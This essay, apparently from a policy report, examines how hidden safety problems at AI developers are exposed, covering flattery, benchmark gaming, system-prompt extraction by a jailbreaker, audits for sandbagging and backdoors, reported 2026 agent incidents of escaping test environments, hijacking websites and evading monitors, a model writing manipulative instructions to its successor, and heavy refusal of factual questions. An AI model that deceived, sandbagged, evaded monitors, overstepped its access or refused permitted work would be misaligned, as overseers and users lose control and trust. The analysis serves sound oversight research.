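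OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off" before the launch. It went ahead because it had no launch test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and people in a small trial liked the update. This is closer to a failure to notice than to concealment. Users exposed the flattery, but only OpenAI could reveal that it had overruled its testers.

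Outsiders also tried to work out the cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. He compared the prompts from before and after the rollback and found a change that could have encouraged flattery. OpenAI mostly blamed training, including a new reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that nobody could have seen by questioning the model.

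The problems with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, came from its instructions. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in February xAI admitted to a change that had kept Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. The company blamed a former OpenAI employee. Early on 14 May someone at xAI changed the prompt again, and Grok began to talk about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog.

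Users of X noticed Grok's behaviour at once, and Aric Toler, a reporter at The New York Times, documented it the same day. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how it stopped within hours. Someone deleted many of the answers. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then announced an "unauthorized modification" without saying who had made it. By then users had screenshots, so deleting the answers could not hide what had happened. Private chatbot conversations may leave no such public record.

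xAI then published Grok's system prompts, which made it easier for outsiders to catch further changes of that kind. But tests in April had already found Grok avoiding its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump while, according to xAI, the prompt stayed the same. The company may have changed the model by other means, such as further training, and a published prompt cannot reveal that. Publication did not prevent new trouble either. In July Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported.

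The Llama 4 case involved a misleading test score rather than a harmful tendency. When Meta launched the model on 5 April 2025, it advertised a high score on LMArena, a site that ranks models by having people choose between two answers. In the launch text, which Willison reproduced, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" but did not explain that this version differed from the one people could download. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

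Questions from the AI community led LMArena to investigate. By 8 April it had published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and it said that Meta should have made clear that the model was "customized" to please people (quoted in Willison, 2025). The comparisons showed long answers full of emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena then tested the public version, and a few days later a user found it in 32nd place (the post appears in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*). LMArena could test this version without asking Meta for anything because Meta had published its weights.

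LMArena had reasons to be lenient with Meta, because it needs developers to submit their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the site published that same month, suggested that concessions to some large providers had helped make its rankings unreliable.

The most recent of the four cases is comical, but the developer knew about the behaviour for much longer than in the other three. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that staff then examined the model's verbal habits and found that it used the word "goblin" 175% more often than before, which did not alarm them. In March 2026, after the habit had grown with GPT-5.4, they traced it to a reward meant to give ChatGPT an optional "Nerdy" personality.

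GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI told its coding agent, Codex, not to mention goblins. The instruction was in code the company had made public, as Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported, and users began to guess at the reason. OpenAI explained the habit on 29 April, about five months after first measuring it.

Even this habit was hard for one person to study. *goblin mode 24 hours later* describes spending about an hour asking OpenAI's models single questions without getting them to bring up goblins, although LMArena could see the pattern in its own traffic. At one point the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. A researcher who kept the default settings would therefore have had little chance of finding the source.

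| Behaviour | What the developer knew before users complained | Release or change to first public reports | Release or change to explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Some testers had doubts | 3 days or less | 8 days |
| Grok's "white genocide" answers | Someone at xAI had changed the prompt | Same day | Less than 2 days |
| Llama 4's special version | Meta had built it and submitted it | 3 days or less | 3 days, from LMArena |
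| OpenAI's goblins | Apparently little; it measured the habit after the first complaints | Within weeks | About 5 months |

These lags are far shorter than those for corporate fraud, but all four behaviours were conspicuous and frequent enough for many people to notice. None was a dangerous tendency that a developer had found and decided to hide. The cases are good evidence that users will catch an obvious problem in a popular product, but almost no evidence about whether they would catch a subtler one.

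Users also cannot find problems in case 2, in which the model stays inside the company. *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* (Pearl, 2026) describes six incidents from the previous six months that OpenAI disclosed in September. In one, an unreleased model was summarising its work so that a later copy of itself could continue. In 27 cases during training, it wrote what amounted to manipulative instructions to that copy. The public knows about this only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

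### Searching for a planted objective

The hidden behaviours that outsiders have found in real models do not show how many they have missed. Researchers can get around this by planting a behaviour in a model and asking other people to find it.

Anthropic ran an exercise of this kind in 2025. It trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams that knew nothing about this to investigate. Three of the four found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). The team that failed could only query the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. One team's failure is weak evidence, but *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports a 0% success rate for investigators with realistic knowledge who questioned the model directly.

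The UK AI Security Institute set a harder task in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A model is sandbagging when it performs below its real ability in a test. One team prepared five models, of which two were sandbagging and three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models. They could question the models and read their activations, but not train them.

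The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly identified all three honest models as sandbaggers. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5 correct answers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, which made the results hard to interpret.

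The false accusations matter as much as the miss, because a researcher who publicly accuses a developer of hiding something has to be right. In this game, strange behaviour was a poor indicator of whether anything was being hidden. However, five models and one auditing team are too few to give a reliable error rate, and the other team had set out to fool the auditors. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a problem that arises by accident may be easier to detect.

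*AuditBench* has more data because it uses an AI agent instead of human investigators. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour into a model in four ways, which gave 56 models, and also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and it succeeded if any was right.

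With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs, though its success rate varied widely between behaviours. It discovered an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but it rarely noticed when a model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally.

The best tool raised the success rate to 58%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Such tools need no access to a model's internals, but a developer can choose not to let customers prompt its model this way. Tools that read or changed the model's activations did worse than the best text-based ones. Access to the weights is therefore less of an advantage than one might expect, at least for an agent that doesn't use them very well.

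The hardest group of models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. The success rate for this group averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

These rates overstate success in one respect, because a researcher with ten theories still has to find out which is true. They may be too low in another, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one would probably find more. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces than those that emerge gradually, so real problems could be harder to find than planted ones.

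Lamerton and Roger studied a behaviour with a much narrower trigger. Their models secretly favoured one politician, and encouraged harmful acts on that person's behalf only when a user already held extreme views. With such users, the behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations. Auditors who could only query the models never found it unless they knew which politician to ask about, even when they knew what kind of user would trigger it. When they knew the name, the most successful technique worked in 17% of attempts on one model and much less often on most others.

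Each of those zeros comes from only 30 answers, so the true success rate could be as high as about 10%. But the pattern held across three model sizes and five techniques, and an automated auditing program did no better. Checking the training data worked even when only about 3% of it was harmful, but almost no one except the developer can do that for a commercial model.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Results in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) suggest that undirected testing seldom finds one. Researchers had a model with a known backdoor produce 512 texts without any prompt, and only one was related to the hidden behaviour. That text stood out when they compared activations between models, but it only hinted at the subject of the trigger.

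With better methods, testers can find some backdoors from a model's answers alone. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) exposed backdoors in five of six models by returning each model's answers to it as new prompts. Repeating the same prompt worked for only one of 120 combinations of prompt and model. Because the study covered only six models, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%, and the method has not yet been tested on more advanced triggers.

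Even researchers who have a model's weights and training data may miss a problem. *ToxScreen* (2026) points out that one method for recovering harmful training examples from a model's weights assumes that the trigger is a single fixed phrase at the start of a prompt, so it is unreliable for triggers that vary. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that harmful examples with little effect by themselves could create a backdoor when mixed with harmless examples of the same kind. Someone who tested only the suspicious part of a training set might therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe.

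A developer that knows about a triggered behaviour has a large advantage over everyone else because it knows which input causes the behaviour. An employee could remove that advantage by leaking the trigger. If the model is publicly available, a one-sentence description of the trigger would let thousands of people confirm the employee's claim within minutes, without any stolen documents.

### Watchdogs that compare promises with releases

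Some watchdog groups look for broken commitments instead of testing models, comparing what a developer promised with what it reports having done. The Midas Project did this in its SB 53 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. It could not find the safeguards meant to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, the company said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model both posed high cybersecurity risk and could work independently for long periods. It had written this in the safety report that accompanied the model. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing", because SB 53 mostly requires a company to choose its own safety plan and be honest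 about following it.

The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune, so a watchdog may not learn whether anyone has acted on its complaint. The dispute over wording shows a more basic problem, which is that a developer is easier to catch breaking a precise framework than a vague one. This gives companies a reason to promise less or write less clearly, though the public can at least see when a company weakens a published promise.

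This kind of comparison takes few resources and no technical access, but it works only if the developer describes its conduct truthfully. If OpenAI had falsely written that the safeguards were in place, the Midas Project would have found no discrepancy.

A watchdog can also compare a released model's behaviour with its developer's promises. During the GPT-4o episode, for example, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune that OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave had an entire section against flattery.

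### Bans and legal risk

Testing for dangerous behaviour often looks like misuse. Someone who wants to know whether a model will help with a cyberattack has to ask it for help with one, and companies' terms of service typically forbid attempts to get around safeguards. A developer can close a tester's account for this, which ends the research and prevents the tester from repeating the result for a sceptical journalist. It could also threaten to sue. Whistleblower laws offer testers little protection, because they generally cover people who learn of wrongdoing through their work, and an independent tester does not work for the developer.

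In 2024 several hundred researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue people who test models in good faith. The main objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. A company could reduce that risk by registering testers in advance, but it would then decide who may look for its mistakes, as it already does with embedded assessors. An independent body could register testers instead. A safe harbour could also require testers to report dangerous findings privately first, as long as a deadline kept the company from delaying publication forever.

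Researchers protected from bans would still lack the developer's records. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* proposes structured access to data on how people use models and what goes wrong. It warns that such disclosures could expose companies to lawsuits, and concludes that they probably also require legal safe harbours. With even a carefully anonymised sample of conversations, outsiders could look for rare behaviours that they have almost no chance of finding by testing one prompt at a time.

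Few researchers study how models behave in the areas where mistakes could do the most harm. The same paper found, using data that end in March 2025, that only 4% of companies' AI papers and 6% of those from leading universities dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial use. This suggests that better access to models would help only if more researchers wanted to use it.

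## Journalists, lawsuits and investors

Journalists, lawyers and investors are better placed than other outsiders to get evidence from people who already have it, but not to find a rare behaviour by testing a model. A journalist can offer a source anonymity, and a lawyer can ask a judge to order a company to hand over its records. Investors can pay for research, because learning bad news about a listed company early can be very profitable.

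### How a leak becomes a story

An exposé usually starts when one person contacts a reporter. That person may be mistaken or hold a grudge, so the reporter looks for a second source or a document, and confirms that any document is genuine. Before publishing, she asks the company to respond to her findings. If the company falsely denies them, it risks being caught, because it does not know what other evidence she has.

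Reuters followed these steps in 2025. Its reporter Horwitz obtained an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and deleted the passages about flirting with children after Reuters asked about them. The story appeared on 14 August, and the next day Senator Josh Hawley demanded that Meta preserve its records and give Congress documents (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). Without the internal document, users could have discovered that a chatbot flirted with children but not that Meta had approved it.

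OpenAI kept a security breach out of the news for much longer. Early in 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a staff forum. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024), executives told the board, and told employees at an all-hands meeting that April. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not alert the FBI either (Fortune, 2024).

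The New York Times revealed the breach on 4 July 2024, citing two people familiar with it, in a story The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). That was about 15 months after the all-hands meeting, so a secret can evidently last more than a year even when a company's whole staff has had the chance to hear it.

The breach had led Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee, to warn the board in a memo that the company was not protecting its secrets well enough from foreign governments. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024 and denied that the memo was the reason. On a podcast about a month before the Times story, he alluded to a security incident, though nobody has shown that he was a source for the story.

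### The press in 2026

Reporters had far more potential sources in 2026. By 26 September, OpenAI had warned over 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026), and any of them could talk to reporters. That same week, Nolan (2026) reported in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that researchers had discovered undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico. The agents might still have been active that month.

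Two days later Mills was the first to report that developers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Her sources described models that escaped from test environments, hijacked websites and tried to get around monitors. OpenAI told her it had paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

Most of these stories added to a scandal that was already public. Fortune (2026) was the first to report that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI admitted it the same day, so the report brought the attack to light hours early at most. The Wall Street Journal's story on Google's Gemini model is stronger evidence that the press can expose concealed problems, because Google had already kept quiet about the model's break-ins for about seven weeks and might otherwise never have disclosed them.

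Reporters also learned more about OpenAI's takeover of the German programming wiki after outside researchers discovered it. According to Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, OpenAI hid the takeover for weeks because its model had done the same thing in the Hugging Face attack.

Many of these 2026 incidents involved other people's systems, so reporters could check them with a victim or against a website. A dangerous tendency in an unreleased model is much harder to confirm, because the only people who can do so may be a few colleagues on one team. It may also be hard to explain to readers. Anthropic's accidental training on its model's chain of thought matters to specialists, but an editor could reasonably have turned down a story about it.

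On the other hand, frontier developers are so well known that even their small problems make news, unlike those of most companies that falsify their accounts. Reporters who succeed can also expect recognition. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* honours their work on Meta, including a later story about the company's income from fraudulent advertisements, which drew on another set of internal documents.

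### Who deserves the credit

The New York Times exposed the OpenAI breach and Reuters exposed Meta's rules, but in both cases the information almost certainly came from somebody with inside knowledge.

Under the rule that Dyck and colleagues used for fraud, employees would probably get credit for revealing the OpenAI breach, because the story cited two people familiar with it. The media would get credit for revealing Meta's rules, because the story cited a document without identifying who had supplied it. The second result is misleading, because someone with access to the document must have passed it on.

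Any ranking of the ways safety problems at AI developers come to light should therefore put employees higher, and the press lower, than the headlines suggest. The press still contributes substantially, because most employees who leak need a journalist to check their claims, protect their identities and reach the public.

The overlap also matters when adding up the channels' exposure rates. Suppose employees take a certain kind of secret to reporters at a rate of 0.10 a year, and reporters confirm and publish half of what they hear. The secret then comes out at a rate of 0.05 a year, which gives a 22% chance of exposure within five years. Counting the same leaks under both employees and journalists would double the rate to 0.10 and raise the estimated chance to 39%.

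### What a lawsuit can force out

During discovery, the pretrial stage of an American civil case, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents, answer written questions and send witnesses to testify under oath. The documents can include e-mails, test results and drafts of a system card, and courts can punish a company that destroys them. Users, victims and journalists have no comparable power to obtain this evidence outside a lawsuit.

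However, a court will normally hear only a plaintiff who has suffered some harm, and it will dismiss a complaint that does not allege enough facts to make the claim plausible. A plaintiff therefore needs to know a good deal about a concealed problem before she can demand the documents that would reveal it. In case 4, where the problem stays inside the company, there may be nobody who can sue.

A lawsuit from November 2026 shows how much plaintiffs depend on problems already being public. The Associated Press's *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026) reports that the groups suing want to halt further development. The introduction to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists four incidents, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police and a break-in at an Australian health database,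 and cites a news report for each in a footnote.

If the case reaches discovery, the groups could ask all five companies for records of unreported incidents. They may not get that far, because California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it diverted staff time to fight an unlawful practice.

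Even a plaintiff who obtains the records may be unable to publish them. Judges routinely approve protective orders that bar both sides from disclosing documents exchanged in discovery. The public usually sees a document only if someone attaches it to a court filing or presents it at trial, and the company can still ask the judge to seal it. Few civil cases reach trial, and many settlements require both sides to stay silent. A developer has the strongest reason to settle when its files are most damaging, so the records that become public are probably less damaging than the ones that stay private.

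Prosecutors can demand records without having suffered any harm. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave the suspect in a mass shooting. The state subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten harm. But prosecutors generally keep such material confidential unless they bring charges.

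### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August that year and included his conversations as evidence, according to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*. They alleged that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death and that OpenAI had failed to step in although it could identify and stop dangerous conversations (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). The family already had the conversations, so they did not need discovery to obtain the most important evidence.

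On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a post admitting that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It said it had learned this over time, so it must have known before the lawsuit. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, had been public for 15 months. The weakness is an example of a hidden model behaviour, and publicity from the suit seems to have brought it to light before any court had ordered OpenAI to disclose anything.

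Discovery could reveal more. The *First Amended Complaint* includes two claims that OpenAI failed to warn users of a danger. What the company knew about that danger, and when, is relevant to both claims, so the parents can request its internal safety tests.

The case also shows that a company does not fully control what stays sealed. OpenAI submitted the conversations to the court under seal, but the family later chose to keep only part of them private. OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on the rest (OpenAI, 2025).

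Other complaints rely on journalism for their inside information. A suit over another death, Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week. It quotes an employee who said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The Washington Post had published that remark in July 2024, almost two years before the complaint.

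### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who had donated $38 million to OpenAI, sued it in 2024 over its change from a charity into a business. He should have been an ideal plaintiff for exposing the company's secrets, because he could afford as many lawyers as he needed, owned a rival company and was willing to go to trial. The trial ran from late April to mid-May 2026, and the jury sided with OpenAI. Musk said he would appeal (KTVU's *Live updates* (2026)).

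The trial revealed little new about safety. In one of the most specific revelations, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company to follow its process reliably.

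This was a broken safety commitment, and the test had taken place in 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at the company, had already described it to The New York Times in June 2024. Testimony under oath two years later made the story harder to dispute.

Other evidence was mostly about the parties' characters and early intentions. In a 2015 e-mail, one of the exhibits collected by The Verge (2026), Sam Altman proposed that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Musk conceded that being for-profit created some safety risk at his own company, xAI (Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*). When OpenAI's lawyer asked him about xAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card, he asked why it would be a card (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)). Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to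 Credibility* (2026) reported no smoking gun after two weeks of testimony.

The subject of the lawsuit probably explains much of this. Discovery covers only what is relevant to the claims, and Musk's claims concerned a charity's money and mission. In February the two sides were still arguing over what the jury would see, including material on AI safety (Koenig, 2026, *Musk, OpenAI Spar Over AG OKs, Altman Firing, AI Safety*).

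A suit by a dismissed employee may deal more directly with safety problems. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes one from June 2026. To decide whether xAI fired the engineer for his warnings, a court would have to look at what he had warned about.

### How investors find fraud

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. If the price falls from $100 to $80, she makes $20 a share before costs. This gives her a reason to spend months studying a company's published accounts, looking for profits that rise while cash does not, or for odd deals between the company and its executives. The short seller James Chanos told Congress that Enron had been earning only about 7% on its capital despite its impressive profits. He had also noticed that executives were selling their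 shares and that the notes on certain partnerships made no sense.

Financial analysts read the same documents and question managers, but they are paid for forecasts and recommendations, whereas short sellers profit when the share price falls. Short sellers and analysts together exposed more than a quarter of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied.

Neither method works well for a concealed safety problem, because developers don't publish safety accounts whose figures have to add up. An investor could look for indirect signs, such as a delayed release or the sudden departure of safety staff. She could also pay experts to test a released model, then bet against the company before publishing the results. That would provide new funding for case 1, but only if she expected the findings to lower the share price.

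Short sellers also need shares to sell. Until 2026, investors could not bet directly against most of the companies that specialise in frontier AI.

| Developer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq since 19 November |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, listed since 2004 |
| Meta | Listed since 2012 |
| OpenAI | Apparently still private; filed confidentially for a listing in June |

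Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), more than any company before it (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*). OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own IPO (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). On Anthropic's first day of trading, the investment bank Needham recommended buying the shares, and staff could sell 10% of theirs (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). The shares have traded for only two weeks, which is far too short a time to show whether investors will scrutinise Anthropic's safety claims.

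### What a listing adds

A listed American company must publish regular accounts and have an outside auditor check the yearly ones. The auditor examines revenue, costs and debts, and has no reason to read safety tests unless a problem could lead to a large payment, such as a legal settlement.

Investors' ability to sue over misleading statements is a more useful change. People who buy shares in an initial public offering can sue over a seriously misleading prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For most later statements, they have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that investors cannot sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule unless it makes something the company did say misleading.

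In March 2018, for example, Alphabet's subsidiary Google found that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers since 2015. Google fixed the fault but did not tell the public. An internal memo had warned that disclosure would attract regulators. The Wall Street Journal reported the story in October, seven months after Google found the fault.

In the meantime, Alphabet had stated in its quarterly filings that its risks had not materially changed. Shareholders sued, and in 2021 a federal appeals court let much of the case proceed. The court held that a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million, 350 times the maximum fine for a single violation of California's SB 53.

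The shareholders in that case sued under securities law only after the newspaper story, so the company had to pay for the concealment, but the lawsuit did not expose it. The threat of such payments may still persuade other companies to disclose problems earlier.

The SEC's whistleblower programme can also reward outsiders for original analysis of public information, so an analyst who showed that a developer had lied to investors could claim a share of the penalties if they exceeded $1 million. A listed company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. That rule concerns the company's own systems and data, so it would cover the theft of a model's weights if the loss was material, but not a model's attack on somebody else.

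### Why a danger may not matter to shareholders

Most of these duties apply only to material facts, those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. American courts judge whether a possible event is material by how likely it is and how large it would be relative to the company as a whole.

Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, but the harm to everyone else has no such limit. Suppose that a developer discovers a tendency with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 people and bankrupts the company. The expected number of deaths is 100. If the company is worth $965 billion, as Anthropic was when it filed for its listing, the expected loss to shareholders is $965 million, or 0.1%, which is less than the shares might move on an ordinary day.

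Smaller problems matter even less to investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so the company took in SB 53's maximum fine about every eight minutes. A fault in xAI's chatbot is material only if it matters to SpaceX as a whole, including its rocket and satellite business. Google and Meta have been listed for years, yet the public still learned about the Gemini break-ins and Meta's chatbot rules from the press.

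Safety problems now cost developers a lot of money. The US government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models for almost three weeks in June, and OpenAI paused important training runs in September. A developer that hid a problem likely to provoke such a response might well be hiding a material fact. But these costs depend on somebody finding out, so the expected cost to shareholders remains low if a problem is likely to stay secret and harm nobody soon.

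Anthropic's prospectus shows that a company can warn investors at length without revealing a particular problem. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that its models had become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

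That is unusually frank for a prospectus, but Mowshowitz thinks the document still plays down the danger and treats alignment problems mostly as ordinary business matters. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Broad warnings also protect the company, because an investor who later sues over a deceptive model will have to explain why she ignored them. The Alphabet ruling limits that defence if the company already knew of a specific case.

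Worried shareholders may have little influence. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to keep control for a long time through a special class of shares, so other investors could sell but probably could not force an inquiry by voting.

### Insurers and rival developers

Developers have good reason to answer truthfully when an insurer asks about past incidents before selling a policy, because the insurer may refuse to pay if they lied. But the insurer has no reason to publish the answers, and it can protect itself by raising the price or excluding AI from the policy. Insurers may not cover the most serious dangers, and they will not investigate a risk they have not accepted. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

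Rival developers have the skill to find a dangerous tendency and a commercial reason to publicise it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results on 27 August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons and terrorist attacks. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, though they made fewer false statements than OpenAI's models.

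These were useful findings about models that millions of people were already using. But each company needed the other's permission to test with fewer safeguards, and a developer that embarrassed its partner could expect the same treatment. If a rival published accusations without such an agreement, readers would have good reason to suspect its motives. Neither company gave the other an unreleased model, so the exercise could not have exposed a tendency found only in models deployed internally.

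## A worked estimate of the odds and the delay

The fraud data provide two benchmarks for an estimate. Hidden frauds end, whether exposed or not, at a rate of about 0.35 a year, but those that never stop on their own may come to light at only about 0.12 a year.

### Do the fraud figures transfer?

Only a few companies train frontier models, and heavy press attention should make their secrets harder to keep. When OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026, it announced the filing itself because, it said, "We expect it to leak" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). But prominence does not always make detection more likely. When Dyck and colleagues repeated the Arthur Andersen comparison for companies with less than $750 million in assets, the detection likelihood for class-action frauds was only 0.29, against 0.47 at large companies, probably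 because lawyers gain little from suing a small firm. For restated accounts, however, it was slightly higher at the small companies (0.42 against 0.34). Press attention raises the odds mainly for secrets that many people already know, since a reporter needs a source.

Many AI staff took their jobs partly because they worried about the technology, which should also raise the odds. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* explains why the effect could be small. A company may end up hiring people who think the risk is acceptable, or spread the facts that reveal a danger across teams that rarely talk. It may also dismiss objectors, so that employees expect a replacement would do the same work anyway. The essay offers these as possibilities, not findings. An OpenAI employee who commented on it agreed that selective hiring was "very real" and guessed that the vast majority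 of colleagues did not take extinction risk seriously, but doubted that secrecy between teams mattered much yet. People who cared a lot often left because of stress. Former employees can speak more freely, but they no longer see new problems.

The odds are lower because a concealed safety problem doesn't show up in accounts that must eventually balance. Anthropic's stock market filing, as Mowshowitz describes it, shows its cash, profits and commitments to buy computing power, and a hidden tendency in a model would change none of those figures. A share price can react to a safety problem only after somebody exposes it.

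The odds of exposure fall further when the hidden problem isn't clearly wrongdoing. In 35% of the class-action frauds in Dyck and colleagues' original sample, the company had kept quiet about an underlying breach of the law, such as Sotheby's price-fixing. An investigation of the breach can also reveal the company's silence about it. If a developer hides a tendency that breaks no law, no prosecutor is looking for it. *What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron* (Winecoff, 2024) noted that AI companies, unlike Enron, might face no legal consequences for the harm their systems caused. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, June 2025) found that AI staff had no dedicated protection either. California's SB 53 has since narrowed both gaps, but only for catastrophic risks and violations of safety frameworks.

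A fraud normally has at least one knowing participant, whereas a developer may not recognise its own problem for months. Bova's *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* models part of this delay by simulating tests under limited resources and calculating how late they reveal that a model has crossed a risk threshold. Employees can't leak a problem that nobody has noticed, so the odds of exposure are lower unless users or victims notice it first.

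Models also last much less time than frauds. OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 in about four months, while detected frauds typically last one to two years. Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer test it. If users would expose a tendency at a rate of 0.40 a year but the model is on sale for only six months, they have an 18% chance of finding it. But a tendency can pass to the next model, as OpenAI's goblins did, and the records of an incident can outlast the model that caused it. Rapid replacement therefore lowers the odds of discovery mainly in case 1, a harmful tendency in a released model, and only if the tendency disappears with the model.

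In cases 1 and 3, users or victims hold evidence that has no equivalent in most frauds, so exposure should be faster than the benchmarks. In cases 2 and 4, press attention and worried staff probably do little more than make up for the missing accounts and the unclear law. The middle estimates for those two cases are therefore close to 0.12.

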